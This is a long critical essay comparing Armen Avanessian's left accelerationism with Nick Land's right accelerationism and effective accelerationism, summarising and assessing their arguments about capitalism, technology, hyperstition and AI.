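# Armen Avanessian's left accelerationism compared with Nick Land and effective accelerationism

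## Avanessian's anthologies and the left accelerationist programme

Accelerationism is the view that radical change comes from intensifying the technical and social forces of capitalism, not from resisting them. Its adherents disagree about where the change should lead. Left accelerationists want to move beyond capitalism by turning the technology developed under it to collective ends. The British philosopher Nick Land, whose version is usually called right accelerationism, wants capitalism to run without political restraint. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and took hold in Silicon Valley; its supporters want AI and markets to develop as fast as possible with little or no regulation. Armen Avanessian, an Austrian philosopher and literary theorist, belongs to the left-wing branch, mainly as the editor who collected its texts and brought them to a wider public.

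Accelerationism got its name from an opponent, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. He used "Accelerationism" as the title of a blog post in October 2008 and defined the word in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), in a passage reproduced on Monoskop, an online wiki for art and theory. Noys had in mind three French works of the 1970s: *Anti-Oedipus* by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, *Libidinal Economy* by Jean-François Lyotard and *Symbolic Exchange and Death* by Jean Baudrillard. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On Noys's reading, the French writers concluded that one should crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself, an attitude he summed up as "the worse the better". Alex Williams, who adopted the word for his own politics, acknowledged in *Escape Velocities* (2013) that Noys had meant it as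 a criticism.

Later accelerationists traced their ideas to Marx, Deleuze and Guattari, and Lyotard. David Cunningham's *A Marxist Heresy?* (2015) describes what each contributed. In the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in his notebooks of the 1850s, Marx raised the idea that machinery built to extract profit might serve emancipation once people free it from that purpose. Deleuze and Guattari supplied the term deterritorialisation, for the way capitalism loosens people, goods and customs from their fixed places and rules, and suggested that the revolutionary path might be to take this process further instead of withdrawing from the world market. Lyotard went furthest, notoriously claiming that nineteenth-century workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of the factory and the anonymity of the city as an escape from the body and the village.

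### The two anthologies

Avanessian came to accelerationism from literature. The two earliest monographs listed for him by Zeppelin University (2024) are a study of irony (2010) and a book on the present tense in fiction (2012), the second written with the literary scholar Anke Hennig. In 2013 he edited a German anthology of speculative realism, a philosophical current whose members wanted to think about reality apart from human experience of it. That December, the Berlin press Merve published *#Akzeleration*, a 96-page booklet, and he and the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli held a symposium on accelerationism in Berlin.

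The contents, as Monoskop lists them, are an odd mixture for a political tract. They include texts by Land, his left-wing critics Williams and Nick Srnicek, and Noys, who had coined the term "accelerationism" to attack the idea. Jungle World, a German left-wing weekly, quoted the phrase Avanessian's introduction used to link them, "Wille zur Zukunft" (will to the future). The contributors had little in common even on this point, since they wanted quite different futures.

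The much larger English volume, *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* (hereafter the Reader), followed in May 2014. Avanessian edited it with Robin Mackay (now Maya B. Kronic), director of the British publisher Urbanomic. It has 536 pages, and its four parts are in roughly chronological order. "Anticipations" runs from Marx and the novelist Samuel Butler to the economist Thorstein Veblen. "Ferment" covers the years around 1970, with texts by the feminist Shulamith Firestone, Deleuze and Guattari, and Lyotard. "Cyberculture" collects British writing of the 1990s, including Land's. The last part contains recent essays, among them the manifesto by Williams and Srnicek that had started the revival and, about 150 pages later, another piece by Land.

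In their introduction, the editors call accelerationism a political heresy whose followers respond to capitalism by trying "to accelerate its uprooting, alienating, decoding, abstractive tendencies". This description fits Land better than Williams and Srnicek, who do not want to uproot people further. Mackay explained the choice of texts in Roc Jiménez de Cisneros's interview *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)* (2014). Mackay said that there are many accelerationisms and that each new one adopts some features of its forerunners and rejects others, so a reader has to see them side by side. The aim was to present "a constellation of different positions", not to recruit people to a movement. When asked how Land could belong in a left-wing book, Mackay replied that Land had never pretended to be left-wing.

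Cunningham noted that the Reader, unlike the German booklet, includes nothing by Noys. The Reader also leaves out Land's writing for neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement he joined in the 2010s.

Avanessian co-wrote one short statement of the left-wing programme, which is clearer evidence that he agrees with it than his editing of other people's texts. He wrote *#Accelerationism: Remembering the Future* (2014) with Srnicek and Williams for a newspaper, and the blog Critical Legal Thinking republished it. The three complain that the left has shrunk to defending what remains of the welfare state. They cite an Oxford estimate that automation might replace 47 per cent of current American jobs within twenty years, and they welcome the prospect. They demand full automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income. They write that accelerationism will have become common sense when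 the media report the loss of jobs to machines as a liberation instead of a tragedy.

### What the Manifesto argues

Williams and Srnicek give the reasoning behind those demands in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which they published on the same blog in May 2013 and Avanessian reprinted. They begin with a list of emergencies, the worst being climate breakdown, followed by dwindling water and energy, financial crisis, and automation that capitalism cannot absorb. They say the left has responded with "folk politics", meaning local projects, street protest and endless attention to its own democratic procedures.

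The argument starts from the claim that capitalism has begun to hold back the technology it produced. Companies fight over patents and monopolise ideas. In 1930 Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work three hours a day, but work has instead spread into the rest of life. Cunningham recognises in this Marx's 1859 argument that the relations of production (roughly, who owns what and who works for whom) at a certain stage become fetters on the forces of production. Williams and Srnicek's claim that nothing now develops except slightly better consumer gadgets is harder to defend now that private companies have built large AI models. Their complaint that firms direct technology towards needlessly narrow ends holds up better.

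Williams and Srnicek also claim that a technology's origin does not permanently determine its use. They grant that the existing platforms of production, finance, logistics and consumption favour capitalist relations, but deny that these platforms must always do so. Mackay made this point in the interview with Jiménez de Cisneros by invoking the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin.

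If both claims hold, people can repurpose the infrastructure of capitalism for common use and do not need to smash it. Williams and Srnicek call it "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". They insist that technology will never bring this change about by itself and that political struggle is needed. Planning must follow, because they think it naive to expect a new economy to arise spontaneously after a revolution. It would combine a central authority under collective control with looser networks. They define democracy as collective self-mastery, not as a particular procedure such as voting. They also accept that secrecy and hierarchy have a place in achieving it, which a reader may reasonably find the most worrying claim in the document.

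They name logistics as something to reprogram but do not work through an example. A city that took over an online retailer's delivery network would get warehouses, vans, stock records, and software that forecasts orders and plans routes. The route planner looks for routes that reach every address at the lowest total cost, based on a number that somebody enters for each stretch of road. The retailer measures this cost in money. The city could measure it in hours of driving or kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the same program would return different routes. The forecasting software could estimate how much insulin each district will need next week instead of how many headphones it will buy.

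Other parts of the network would be harder to repurpose. The retailer put its warehouses near customers with money. Its forecasts are based on past purchases, so the data leave out people too poor to buy anything. It bought scanners that time each worker's movements because faster picking meant more profit, and a city that wanted to reduce toil might have to throw them away. Mackay conceded to Jiménez de Cisneros that finding out how deeply a technology is entrenched in capitalist relations takes a great deal of case-by-case analysis. Cunningham was more sceptical. He did not think existing technology was entirely capitalist, but he found it implausible that financial or logistics platforms could be freed from the history that formed them.

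Williams and Srnicek cite Cybersyn as a precedent. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer oversaw this attempt to help run Chile's economy with computers and economic models under Salvador Allende's government. They admit that Cybersyn failed, as did similar Soviet experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, and they blame the political and technical limits of the time. They may be right about the cause, but their programme still has no working example.

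### Speeding up and steering

Cunningham much prefers the idea of repurposing to the word "acceleration". Williams and Srnicek say that acceleration has to be "navigational", in contrast to the mere speed they find in Land. Cunningham objects that speeding up and steering are different things, and that everything of value in the Manifesto is steering. Following Noys, he takes high-frequency trading as a test. Computers that buy and sell in fractions of a second are about as fast as capitalism gets, so an accelerationist ought to welcome them. Yet Williams and Srnicek cannot endorse them, and can only hint at retooling the mathematics for some other purpose. In Cunningham's view, the Manifesto without its rhetoric of speed is an old Marxist demand to appropriate the means of production, or what Bertolt Brecht called refunctioning.

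The best reply is that by acceleration the Manifesto means changing capitalism's parameters, not going faster. Under capitalism, Williams and Srnicek write, we move fast but only "within a strictly defined set of capitalist parameters that themselves never ...". The word has a similar sense in physics, where a car that takes a bend at a steady fifty kilometres an hour is accelerating because its direction changes. Avanessian gives a German version of the same defence in *The Time-Complex. Postcontemporary* (2016), a conversation with the theorist Suhail Malik. *Beschleunigung* means going faster, but people used to say *Akzeleration* of a clock that ran ahead, and so it names a deviation in a movement that would otherwise just repeat. Even Nina Power, who rejected the programme, credited Williams and Srnicek in *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* (2015) with trying to detach acceleration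 from speed.

This clears Williams and Srnicek of confusion but concedes most of Cunningham's point, since an acceleration that consists in changing direction is a form of steering. It also leaves unanswered his other complaint, that the Manifesto identifies no one to do the steering. They call for a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society (the club of economists and intellectuals that prepared the ground for neoliberalism), media reform, and a new class alliance among scattered and insecure workers. These are plans for creating a political agent, and they don't answer Cunningham's question of who would do the repurposing and when.

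### Avanessian's own argument

In his conversation with Malik, held in Berlin in January 2016, Avanessian focuses on time and barely discusses infrastructure. He argues that time itself has changed direction and that the future now comes before the present. The two men call this condition the speculative time-complex, meaning a society in which expected futures shape the present more than the past does.

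Malik's example is finance. In an industrial economy, a manufacturer builds a factory, pays workers, makes a product and profits only after selling it. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the later price of something else, and traders profit now from a price that nobody yet knows. Their guess then changes what they were guessing about. If contracts for autumn wheat rise in March, farmers sow more wheat, and the harvest differs from the one the traders expected.

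Avanessian's examples of preemption come from policing, the military and retail. Surveillance cameras record what people do, while preemptive policing aims to stop people before they act, using a forecast as the reason for an arrest. A preemptive military strike can be self-fulfilling, with the expected enemy appearing in a place after it has been bombed. Retailers' algorithms are moving from recommending goods to sending them before customers ask.

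The claim that time runs backwards is hard to believe if taken literally. Forecasts are made in the present from data about the past, which is why predictive policing can repeat old prejudices. Timo Feldhaus raised a related doubt in Spike Art Magazine's interview *Armen Avanessian*, asking whether things had ever really been different. Avanessian granted that prices have always been assumptions about the future that affect the present, but he said it is new for the structure and rhythm of algorithmic high-frequency trading to set the pattern for everything else. This is a claim about how much weight institutions give to prediction, and in that form it is defensible and rather important.

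He adds a diagnosis of the economy, telling Malik that neoliberalism is turning into "financial neofeudalism". He means that the conditions that support a capitalist economy have started to break down: a secure nation-state, a self-regulating market, growth that creates jobs, and profits that lead to competition instead of monopoly. Malik doubts that the phrase is adequate but accepts that power is becoming more autocratic.

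Avanessian thinks both of the usual political responses make matters worse. The right looks to the past for security. This doesn't disturb anyone in power, and Malik adds that it helps them, because an autocratic order needs legitimacy and tradition can supply it. The critical left treats the present as the place to resist, but finance and the security services are already working on the future, so the left leaves it to them. Avanessian's main example is contemporary art. Artists denounce the market, but they also celebrate personal experience, creativity and the here and now, and he thinks they have helped build the culture in which finance thrives. His argument is stronger against the gallery world than against groups such as trade unions, which have always bargained over future wages and pensions.

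Avanessian calls his alternative *Zukunftsgenossenschaft*. The ordinary German word for being contemporary, *Zeitgenossenschaft*, contains the word for comrade, and his coinage makes one a comrade of the future, approaching the present from there. He explains this through grammar. "I could go" expresses a possibility and "I go" a fact, and between them lies a hidden command, "Go!" Derivatives and predictive policing skip the possibility and treat one calculated future as settled. Avanessian wants a politics that keeps several futures open and then acts to bring one about. Malik objects that language is too narrow a basis for this, because infrastructures do most to organise society. Malik has a point, since Avanessian's proposal is more about how to think than about what to build. Williams and Srnicek, though vague, offer more on what to build.

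### Fictions that make themselves real

Avanessian's most practical contribution is a technique he took from Land's circle. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around Sadie Plant and Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, coined the word hyperstition for a fiction or idea that helps to make itself real because people believe it and act on it. In a bank run, the simplest case, a rumour that the bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, Avanessian and Hennig want the left to use the method too. They distinguish progressive hyperstitions, which build confidence and cohesion and which somebody navigates as they spread, from reactionary ones, which spread fear and panic and create the chaos Land valued.

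Their main example is *Hyperstition*, the film that Avanessian made with the artist Christopher Roth. In it, a man who introduces himself as Suhail Malik looks back from 2026 on a summer school held in Berlin in 2014, and says that what people remember of the school is mostly the film. The film neatly demonstrates hyperstition on a small scale. Avanessian and Hennig write that one can speak of progressive acceleration only if reality changes in an emancipatory way. This test is a problem because nobody can know whether it has been met until afterwards, so anyone who launches a hyperstition in good faith is experimenting on other people.

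### The charge of recklessness

The most common accusation against the whole school is that it covertly defends surrender to technology, to the detriment of democracy and the planet. Laurent de Sutter reports in *The Logistics of Acceleration* that critics have read the Manifesto this way since 2013. The Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi holds that acceleration only adds to the power of capital, according to Michael Gardiner's summary in *Critique of Accelerationism* (2017).

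When Jiménez de Cisneros raised the charge of recklessness, Mackay said it was true of the 1990s, when Land and his friends sided with the growth of intelligence and dropped all caution about what capitalism might do to human beings. The newer writers, he said, had restored a concern for social justice. He added that restraint is not automatically safe either, because many people on a crowded planet would die if everyone retreated to local organic food and local power. Mackay offered no figures for this, and few critics of the Manifesto propose anything so drastic, but his underlying point that stopping would also harm people is fair.

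Williams and Srnicek are more careful than their reputation suggests. They promise only to estimate the likely range of outcomes of their actions and to correct course as they learn. But they never describe how a collective would decide that a technology was too dangerous to build at all. Acting first and adjusting later suits a delivery network, where a bad route wastes an afternoon, much better than it suits a technology whose first serious failure cannot be undone.

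Avanessian has said little about artificial intelligence in these terms. The machines he and Malik discuss in their conversation are forecasting systems, and he was relaxed about the ones that sell things. "I don't think that all this is necessarily bad," he said, provided people learn to deal with them. Only Malik mentions artificial general intelligence, once, while summarising another writer's essay.

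Avanessian has since moved on from the label, which he may never have fully adopted. The word "acceleration" appears in the titles of books he edited, but not in the title of any monograph on Zeppelin University's list. The later titles continue his theme of time. The subtitle of *Konflikt* (2022) is about why we must solve tomorrow's problems today, *Flüchtigkeitsmanagement* (2023) is about media technologies, and the subtitle of *Planeten Denken* (2024) includes the term "hyper-anticipation". The first entry on the list is a book of letters to his son, forthcoming in 2035. He appears to have made no public statement on effective accelerationism.

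## Nick Land's case for unrestrained capitalism, and the left's answer

Nick Land denies that anyone can steer capitalism the way Williams and Srnicek propose. He describes it as a self-reinforcing process that becomes more intelligent as it grows and will eventually stop depending on the people who started it. He thinks this process is well under way, and he supports it.

Land developed the theory at Warwick in the 1990s, partly with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which dates from 1995 according to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*. Its members mixed French philosophy with rave music, science fiction films and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Mackay and Avanessian note in their introduction to the Reader that the group sided with the Terminator against the humans it hunts. Much of the group's writing is half fiction. In his 1994 text *Meltdown*, Land describes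 a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth, and declares that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He set out the reasoning more soberly twenty years later in "Teleoplexy", an essay for the Reader.

### A loop without a set point

"Teleoplexy" starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who explained capital as an indirect method of production. A man who fishes with his hands and takes a week to make a net eats less that week but far more afterwards. Making the net is both saving and technical improvement, and Land concludes that under capitalism technology and economics are one process. A company's profit pays for better machines, the machines bring in more profit, and competitors have to do the same or lose their customers.

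In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land contrasts this loop with a thermostat, which shrinks differences. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and an open window cools the room to 16, the heating comes on and might close half the remaining gap every ten minutes, bringing the room to 18, 19 and then 19.5 degrees. Reinvestment enlarges differences instead. Suppose a firm owns machines worth £100,000, earns 10 per cent a year on them and spends it all on more machines. It has about £259,000 worth after ten years and £11.7 million worth after fifty. A rival that starts £10,000 ahead and reinvests at the same rate is about £26,000 ahead after ten years.

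Unlike a thermostat set to 20 degrees, capital's feedback loop has no target, so no amount of capital is enough. Land calls this endless departure from any fixed state "deterritorialisation", which he says is "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about". For Land, the loop's only purpose is to continue, so mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

The obvious engineering objection is that runaway loops burn out. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls until someone pulls the plug or the equipment fails. In "Circuitries", a 1992 essay reprinted in the Reader, Land quotes a textbook version of this objection and answers that it covers only short-range runaway, because a long-range runaway process survives by continually redesigning itself. Industry did something like this when it moved from charcoal to coal and then to oil. Still, Land offers no proof that capitalism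 can do so indefinitely. His theory depends on capitalism being an exception, since he concedes in "Teleoplexy" that explosions last only "in the most radically anomalous cases".

### From profit to machine intelligence

Land calls the process intelligent because thousands of firms try different methods, the ones that lose money disappear, and the survivors' prices carry information that no single person has. Asset prices also include forecasts, so expected future values already direct what people build, much as in Malik's account of derivatives. "Teleoplexy" describes how such a price system might direct more and more money into automation, until machines copy and improve themselves. Land calls this point "Techonomic Singularity".

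Land's argument is weakest where it moves from profit to intelligence. Markets reward whatever sells, and a slot machine that keeps people playing is profitable without making anything more intelligent. Land knows that prices are a poor measure of what he wants to track. He says that turning them into objective data is an extreme challenge, and he allows that research might disconfirm the singularity, so "Teleoplexy" is more tentative than his reputation suggests.

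Compound growth also does not by itself lead to a singularity. At a steady 10 per cent a year, capital doubles about every seven years, whereas a singularity requires the doubling times to shrink. Land's *Meltdown* illustrates this kind of acceleration with a series of dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continued, infinitely many further thresholds would arrive by 2012. This did not happen, and neither did the "really big upheaval" that, as Compact recalls, Land told the *Guardian* in 1995 to expect in 1996.

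Doubling times could shrink, though, if machines took over the work of inventing better machines, because the rate of return would then rise along with the capital. Land therefore has to treat artificial intelligence as what the loop becomes when it no longer needs human inventors, rather than as one more product of capitalism. He put this more luridly in 1993, when he called the history of capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. He still meant it fairly literally in 2025, when he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the CCRU's spirits were roughly "time-traveling AIs from the future". The feedback argument is stronger without this claim, since it needs only ordinary causes that come before their effects.

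The AI boom of 2025 and 2026 is the closest thing yet to the loop Land described. Companies sell access to their models, spend the money on chips to train stronger ones, and use the existing models to write software for the next. Much of the spending depends on profits that investors expect but have not yet seen. But people still approve the budgets and the power stations and direct much of the research, so the loop does not yet run without them. The boom also doesn't show that the market itself is an intelligence, since natural selection produced intelligent animals without being intelligent.

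Land's best prediction was his bet on neural networks in *Meltdown* in 1994, when many AI systems followed rules that experts had written by hand. Neural networks learn from examples, and nobody can fully predict their behaviour. Large language models are neural networks. "You train it, rather than being able to program it," Land told Compact in autumn 2025, and he counts this as a triumph for decentralised, bottom-up technology.

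Land was less right about decentralisation. In a 1994 BBC documentary he said that companies and computers were both moving from central command to flat webs, but today a few very large companies train the strongest models. "Teleoplexy" allows for this by saying that corporations, states or intelligence agencies may channel and distort the process, but a theory that fits both outcomes deserves less credit for either.

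### The Human Security System

Land calls everything that holds the process back the Human Security System. Triple Ampersand (2025) explains it as negative cybernetics that always seeks balance, like a thermostat for society. "Teleoplexy" gives central banking, social justice and the balance of power between states as examples of such correction. A tax that took half of the imaginary firm's profit would cut its growth to 5 per cent, leaving it with £163,000 worth of machines after ten years instead of £259,000. Land sees even the question "Which kind of future do we want?" as a brake, because it makes the wishes of existing people the target for correction.

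Land agrees with capitalism's critics that the means of production have become the ends, so that people serve the machines built to serve them. He calls this a "robot rebellion" but does not regard it as a reason to stop. *Meltdown* says that man is, to capital, "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag". On this view, work on AI safety is an attempt to slow capitalism down. "Teleoplexy" mentions "friendly AI" only as a reason someone might give for aborting the singularity.

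Land has two arguments against trying to protect humanity. He gave the first to Bauer and Tomažin (2017), in *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, when they reminded him that he was human too. He said that the self that feels threatened by machine intelligence is an illusion, and that the Human Security System protects this illusion and not "some real thing that is mankind". This is a poor reason for indifference, because pain and grief are real whichever theory of the self is correct, and people who lost their food supply to a machine civilisation would starve.

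His second argument is that resistance is useless. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak in October 2025. He now likes to put this in religious terms. In remarks quoted by Compact, he treats the fear that AI will derail God's plan for the world as heretical, because he believes nothing could derail it. When Sobchak raised Elon Musk's fear that AI might destroy humanity, Land replied that Musk also thinks we live in a simulation, which implies that a superintelligence already exists. He didn't discuss whether Musk's fear was justified.

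"Teleoplexy" undermines this second argument. If someone could abort the singularity, the outcome depends partly on what people do, and they need a reason to remove the restraints. Land's reason is that one should side with intelligence, whoever or whatever has it. Mackay, in his interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, found a "reckless, even romanticist, desire for abolition" at the core of this. Land's recent remarks weaken this reason further. In 2014 he wrote that the process follows a gradient of "absolute but obscure improvement". In 2025, speaking of politics and culture as well as AI, he told Sobchak that the "acceleration isn't progress".

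### Exit instead of democracy

The CCRU expected digital networks to dissolve individual identity into anonymous swarms, but Facebook asked users for their real names. Compact describes the period as one of deep disillusionment for Land. By the 2010s he was living in Shanghai and blogging for neoreaction. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* calls the programmer Curtis Yarvin the closest thing the movement has to a founder and describes Land as its other pole. Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, called the progressive consensus of universities and media "the Cathedral". Land adopted the term and came to identify the Human Security System with this political enemy, writing in 2013 that the Cathedral would turn out to be whatever it takes to prevent a singularity.

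His alternative is exit. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation: complaining, which he called voice, and leaving, which he called exit. Democracy relies on voice, but neoreactionaries wanted exit and put their hopes in charter cities, floating settlements and perhaps Mars.

Land's best argument, which he gave to Bauer and Tomažin, was that science and markets work because they are fragmented and because something outside politics selects the results. Physicists can't make a failed theory true by voting for it, and customers can abandon a company however well its managers argue. Land said that "local failures are great" and global failures "not so great." If many small states tried different laws, people could see which ones worked, and a mistake would harm only one of them.

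The argument is somewhat persuasive as a case for experiment, but exit helps only people who can afford to leave and can find somewhere willing to take them in. It also fits badly with the rest of his theory. A machine intelligence that escaped human control would be a global failure by his own standard, and small competing states would find it harder than large ones to agree on limits.

His views on migration are just as hard to reconcile with a philosophy of loosening every bond. He rejects "Blood and Soil" nationalism as a dead end. But Bauer and Tomažin confronted him with a post in which he complained of "grievance-mongers, rioters, street-criminals, and Jihadists" while insisting that he liked plenty of immigrants and black people. After a long silence, he did not address what he had written about race. He talked instead about social chaos, which he now thinks is a bad cause for accelerationists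 to adopt because the party of order always suppresses it. He told Sobchak that mass immigration alarms him because he likes liberalism. He means an old liberalism of traders and weak governments; in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes him calling the modern kind "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster".

In 2024 American voters gave power to a coalition that included religious conservatives, ethno-nationalists and technology investors, and that Compact finds strikingly similar to the neoreactionary one. They did so through "voice", or democratic participation, which Land had written off as a method. He told Compact that he was in "back to the drawing board mode" and could not claim that events had proved his predictions right.

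### The left's objections

Williams disputed the strongest part of Land's theory, its account of what capitalism does. Land promised endless novelty, but in 2013 Williams saw slightly better gadgets, a stagnant culture and a worsening climate. He thought Land had left out half of Deleuze and Guattari's argument, which is that capitalism restores old customs as fast as it dissolves them. Thatcher and Reagan, for example, deregulated markets while praising the Victorian family.

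The AI boom has made the complaint about gadgets, which the Manifesto shares, out of date. Williams's point about old customs applies better today. He complained that technology had come to serve the individual personality instead of dissolving it, and firms now sell AI largely as a personal assistant or companion.

Williams also reported that the philosopher Reza Negarestani doubted computation could drive the process. Computers work in discrete steps and round off their measurements, while nature is continuous. In a complex system such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow into a very different forecast. This limits what anyone can predict, but it isn't a good argument against machine intelligence, because human brains can't forecast the weather a month ahead either. A machine only has to outperform its rivals, and computers already outperform people at many tasks.

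No new model can settle Williams's philosophical objections. Land treats thinking as one physical process among others, and theory as a stimulant that lets readers feel the speed of capital. Williams replies that this leaves no difference between a good argument and an exciting one, so Land cannot justify his own theory. Land could answer that his theory will be tested against events, like a scientific hypothesis. Such a test could support his predictions but not his advice to cooperate, because what happens doesn't determine what people ought to want.

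Williams and Land also disagree about freedom. Williams says Land cares only about the freedom of capital from human interference. Williams sees freedom as people's ability to govern themselves by rules they have reasons for, which requires the politics that Land dismisses.

### Whether anything but profit can drive progress

Land replies that left accelerationism rests on "a wholly artificial distinction between capitalism and modernistic technological acceleration". He cites an 1848 speech in which Marx voted for free trade because it would hasten the revolution. For Land, intensifying capitalism and destroying it are the same process, since capitalism consists in destroying its own earlier forms. He told Bauer and Tomažin that anyone who wants to end capitalism by completing this process will recommend exactly what capitalism's supporters recommend. He regards Williams and Srnicek's version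 as a managerial attempt at control and writes that it has since collapsed back into ordinary socialism. Cunningham reached much the same verdict from the Marxist side.

Part of this reply is true only by definition. Land says that anything able to feed acceleration consistently will "by essence, be capital". The Soviet state put the first satellite into orbit, and by Land's definition that either was the work of capital or did not count as feeding acceleration consistently. If he means that only profit-seeking markets sustain technical progress, that is a factual claim and needs evidence.

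Mackay told Jiménez de Cisneros that left accelerationists have the "very, very difficult task" of proving that something other than consumer capitalism can drive progress. Otherwise their programme may look like wishful thinking beside Land's realism. He suggested they might look for other motives in the open source movement, whose members write software together and give it away.

State programmes are the larger example, and Williams praises the space programmes of the decades after 1945. He adds that political pressure and budget cuts brought them down in the 1970s, which somewhat supports Land's case. A state can start a large project, but its success doesn't automatically pay for the next one in the way that a firm's profits do.

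The history of AI partly supports both sides. Academic researchers, often with public money, kept developing neural networks through decades when few companies expected to profit from them. Once the method worked, private investment scaled it up faster than any public programme did. Curiosity and public funds were enough to invent the method, but nobody on the left has yet shown what would pay for scaling it without the prospect of profit.

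## What effective accelerationism wants from AI and markets

Effective accelerationists share Land's view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but most expect humans to benefit from it. Four pseudonymous writers launched the movement in an online newsletter in May 2022, and one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced it on Twitter. The name is a retort to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

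In 2026 Verdon said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job. He also said that social media rewarded extremes, so he had invented a character who took the position furthest from the AI safety movement's. His slogans are therefore often cruder than his interviews. He has a commercial stake in the subject, since he founded Extropic, which designs energy-efficient AI hardware.

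### From physics to a duty

Verdon and a co-author set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside. When light shines on a clump of molecules in water, for example, some arrangements of the molecules absorb more light than others. The energy pushes the molecules into new arrangements and then escapes into the water as heat, which makes it hard for them to go back. Over time the clump can drift towards arrangements that are good at absorbing light and giving off heat, a process England calls dissipative adaptation.

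Jezos and bayeslord build on this idea. They argue that living things capture energy, capture more by copying themselves, and use intelligence to find new supplies. They see companies and states as larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation, so they consider it intelligent too. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to grow and use more energy.

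The bottom rung is weaker than they make it sound. They say the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. The exponential comes from a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards:

probability forwards / probability backwards = e^S

Here S is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But we can't use the theorem to compare the likelihood of a future with a large civilisation and one with a small civilisation. Which future arrives also depends on the starting point and the available routes. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years because their atoms can't easily rearrange.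 Under England's physics, matter can become better at using energy, but it won't necessarily do so.

Even if a tendency were guaranteed, it would not create a duty to further it, just as gravity does not oblige anyone to fall. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor refusing to treat a woman's cancer in the belief that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

Verdon's better argument is "accelerate or die". Things that stop adapting lose out to things that don't, so anyone who wants to last should keep adapting. This gives people who want to survive a reason to accelerate, but it is unclear who would survive. Verdon said on Manifold that humans who keep their present biology will slowly die out, while those who change fast will have less and less in common with what they were. That may satisfy someone who cares about civilisation in the abstract, but it might not satisfy someone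 who cares about their grandchildren.

Verdon thinks this attachment to human beings is parochial, like the old belief that the sun went round the Earth. He told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics and that pain is only a noisy signal of danger. But "good" isn't a quantity in physics either, so a physicist can measure how much energy a civilisation uses but not whether it ought to use more. Verdon has replaced concern for human beings with another human value, greater energy use, which is harder to care about.

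Jezos and bayeslord say nobody need worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a central point of disagreement. If the claim is wrong, their programme could fill the galaxy with machines and leave nobody to enjoy it. Jezos and bayeslord offer no evidence for the claim, and chess programs already beat every human player without any sign of having experiences.

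### Progress in watts

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. Type I uses roughly the energy available to a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the scale continuous with a formula in which P is power in watts:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Type I requires 10^16 watts, about 500 times as much as we use now, even though 0.73 is nearly three-quarters of the way to 1 on the scale. At 2 per cent growth a year, getting there would take a little over 300 years.

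Reaching Type I would also heat the Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people produced 10^16 watts from nuclear power and used it on the Earth's surface, it would add about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the heating effect of doubling carbon dioxide. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wants to raise everyone to rich-world energy use and then multiply it by 1,000. For eight billion people at the American level of about 10 kilowatts each, that comes to 8 × 10^16 watts, eight times Type I. The heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even if the energy came from nuclear power, which he says removes the conflict with nature because it emits no carbon. Verdon wants to move computers onto satellites around the sun, which would keep some of the heat away from the Earth.

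A more basic fault is that the scale measures energy use but not what people get for it. Replacing old light bulbs with LEDs lowers K, while a wasteful data centre raises it. Verdon partly corrects for this by saying that civilisation should maximise its total watts multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Efficiency then counts as progress, but the formula still doesn't include anyone's welfare.

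### Markets without a planner

The political programme rests on variance, the number of different things people try at once. Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness. If every firm uses the same method, no better method can win out through competition. On this view, regulation slows discovery by making firms more alike. They add that officials see only part of a complicated economy, use models too simple to predict it, and can be corrupt. Andreessen makes the same case with Friedrich Hayek's argument that the people closest to a transaction know things a central planner never will.

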